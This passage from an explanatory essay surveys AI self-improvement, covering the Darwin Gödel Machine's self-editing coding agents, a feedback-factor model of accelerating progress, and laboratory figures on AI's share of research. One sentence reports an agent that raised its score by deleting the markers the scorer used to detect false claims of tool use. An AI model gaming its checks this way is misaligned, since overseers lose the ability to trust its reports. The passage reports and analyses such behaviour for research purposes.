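AlphaEvolve improves the program its user supplies but doesn't change its own improvement loop. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which an agent edits its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests the result.

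The system started with one coding agent, a short program that gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from its archive. That agent analysed the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code. The new version entered the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Agents with high scores and few offspring were more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive had some chance.

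The best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python software, while the original solved 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features were fairly ordinary, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a task and picking the best. They also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

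Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the original agent made every change, so later agents could not use their better tools to improve their successors, and progress soon tapered off. Another version kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so a single bad change held back every agent after it. The full system outperformed both versions on both tests. Its best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that scored below their own parents, much as Lenski's digital organisms reached their hardest operation through a harmful mutation.

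Choosing the agent with the highest score also selects partly for luck. If 80 agents would each solve 20% of tasks in the long run, and each was tested on 60, the luckiest would probably solve about 33%. Zhang and colleagues retested the strongest SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks, and a score of 50% is far too high for luck to explain. Luck may have raised the best agent's score on Polyglot, where it solved 38% of the 50 tasks used to select it but only 30.7% of the full set.

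A flawed test does more damage when AI systems search for their own improvements, because the search may exploit the flaw. In another trial, Zhang and colleagues wanted agents to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent improved its score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect these claims.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its language model or its rules for choosing parents, and one SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Later systems relax some of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

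Other loops work on model training directly. bhavsarpratik's *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that a 2026 program called autoresearch made about 700 changes to the code for training a small model and kept 20. Together, those 20 cut the time needed to match the performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, averaging about 0.6% each. This looks like Hanson's picture of progress, except that a program does the tinkering.

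### When improvements multiply

Technologies have long helped improve themselves. Machine tools make parts for better machine tools, and engineers design computer chips on computers. When AI systems search for their own improvements, the effect depends on how strong this feedback is.

Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to k further improvements of the same size. If k is less than 1, the total gain is 1 ÷ (1 − k) times the first gain, as with the spread of nut-cracking among apes. That is twice the first gain when k is 0.5 and ten times when k is 0.9. If k stays at 1 or above, the total has no limit.

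Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of fissions that each fission causes through the neutrons it releases. The reaction dies out if k is 0.999 and grows if k is 1.001, so a tiny change in the reactor's design can reverse the outcome.

The outcomes take time to diverge, however. After 1,000 generations, the reaction is 0.37 times its original size in one reactor and 2.7 times in the other. That many generations would take one second if each generation of neutrons lasts a thousandth of a second, but 333 years if each generation of AI models takes four months. People working in an AI industry with a k of 1.001 would therefore notice nothing unusual.

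The effect of crossing k = 1 also depends on how fast k rises and how long each generation takes. People could barely notice the change for years, or it could overwhelm them within months. If k starts at 0.9 and rises by 0.01 each generation, the latest round of improvements shrinks to 57% of the first by the time k reaches 1, and takes about 11 more generations to recover. If k rises by 0.1 instead, the latest round is 16 times as large as the first after ten generations, which is a little over three years at four months per generation or ten weeks at one week per generation.

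Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks k down into

k = (gain in research productivity from better AI × share of that gain that reaches the next model) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing k. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that k exceeds 1, and k can pass 1 before progress looks unusual. The time needed to turn an improvement into a better model also limits how fast gains can grow. With a k of 2 and a four-month cycle, the extra gains cannot double faster than every four months, however much research a company does.

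Burtsev's model also complicates Hanson's argument about rival teams. If each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.6 more at the same laboratory and 0.5 more at the other, neither could sustain growth alone, but together they have a k of 1.1. Copying would stop either laboratory from getting far ahead, while the industry as a whole accelerated. The acceleration might not last, because k falls again if research gets harder more quickly than AI gets more useful.

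### Evidence on the strength of the feedback

Nobody has measured k directly. AI laboratories publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but these mostly measure activity or opinion.

| Measure | Reported value | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" at Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, from its own records |
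| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Increase in productivity from using AI, Anthropic staff | About fourfold | The staff themselves |
| Increase in productivity from using AI, technical workers | 1.4-fold to twofold | The workers themselves, in a METR survey |
| Median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI agents | Near zero in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |

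Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic's measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates on over 90% of the work and is fully autonomous in none of it. The rise since February is striking, but the measure tracks who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code had already become Anthropic's bottleneck.

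OpenAI's spending chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows even less about results. Researchers may spend more because agents have become more useful, or because the newest agents cost more to run. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists attempt a rough estimate of the feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They multiply three quantities:

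1. **The return to research.** Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
2. **The effect of AI on research.** This is how much research productivity rises when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
3. **The effect of algorithms on AI.** Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index.

If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or computing power. For that to happen, the middle quantity must exceed about 0.15, which means each index point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

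Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives 9% per point, which corresponds to a k of about 0.6. Feedback of that strength would eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but would not sustain an acceleration by itself.

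The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%, and k was about 0.3. But they also think each point has become more valuable as models have improved. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those added 19%, which is above the threshold. Two of them call the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

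Surveys are a weak basis for such a calculation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of its models and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. In 2025 it found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

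Anthropic reported in September that it had not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. A constant k of 0.5 would eventually double the pace, so this suggests that k has been lower or that its full effect has not yet arrived. Naam finds no intelligence explosion in the laboratories' data, because OpenAI's results on real research tasks improved slowly while its researchers' use of agents rose sharply.

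These results are evidence against a strong feedback loop so far, but weaker evidence about the most recent months. Work that Claude led in August will mostly affect models that come out later. If k has risen quickly since the spring, the pace of progress up to September would show only part of the increase.

### What could weaken the loop

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the possibility that better AI will help most with work that was not holding research back. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a brief spurt of progress. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would still need half as much as before, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with algorithms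 that take little computing power to test than with those that need large experiments.

The loop could also run fast with little effect outside AI research, because it requires AI that is good at that research, not at law or medicine. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress is more likely in programming and mathematics than in work where success is harder to judge. Economic growth might then give little warning, contrary to Christiano's expectation. However, a narrow system could still discover a method that makes AI better at everything.

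Tom Reed doubts that a data centre could produce such general ability quickly. In *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026), he argues that an AI can learn to solve problems only if it has a source of them, and that this source is slow, expensive contact with the real world. AlphaEvolve's dependence on its test gives this view some support. If Reed is right, finding problems and checking solutions would lengthen each generation, so even a k well above 1 would take longer to produce a visible surge.
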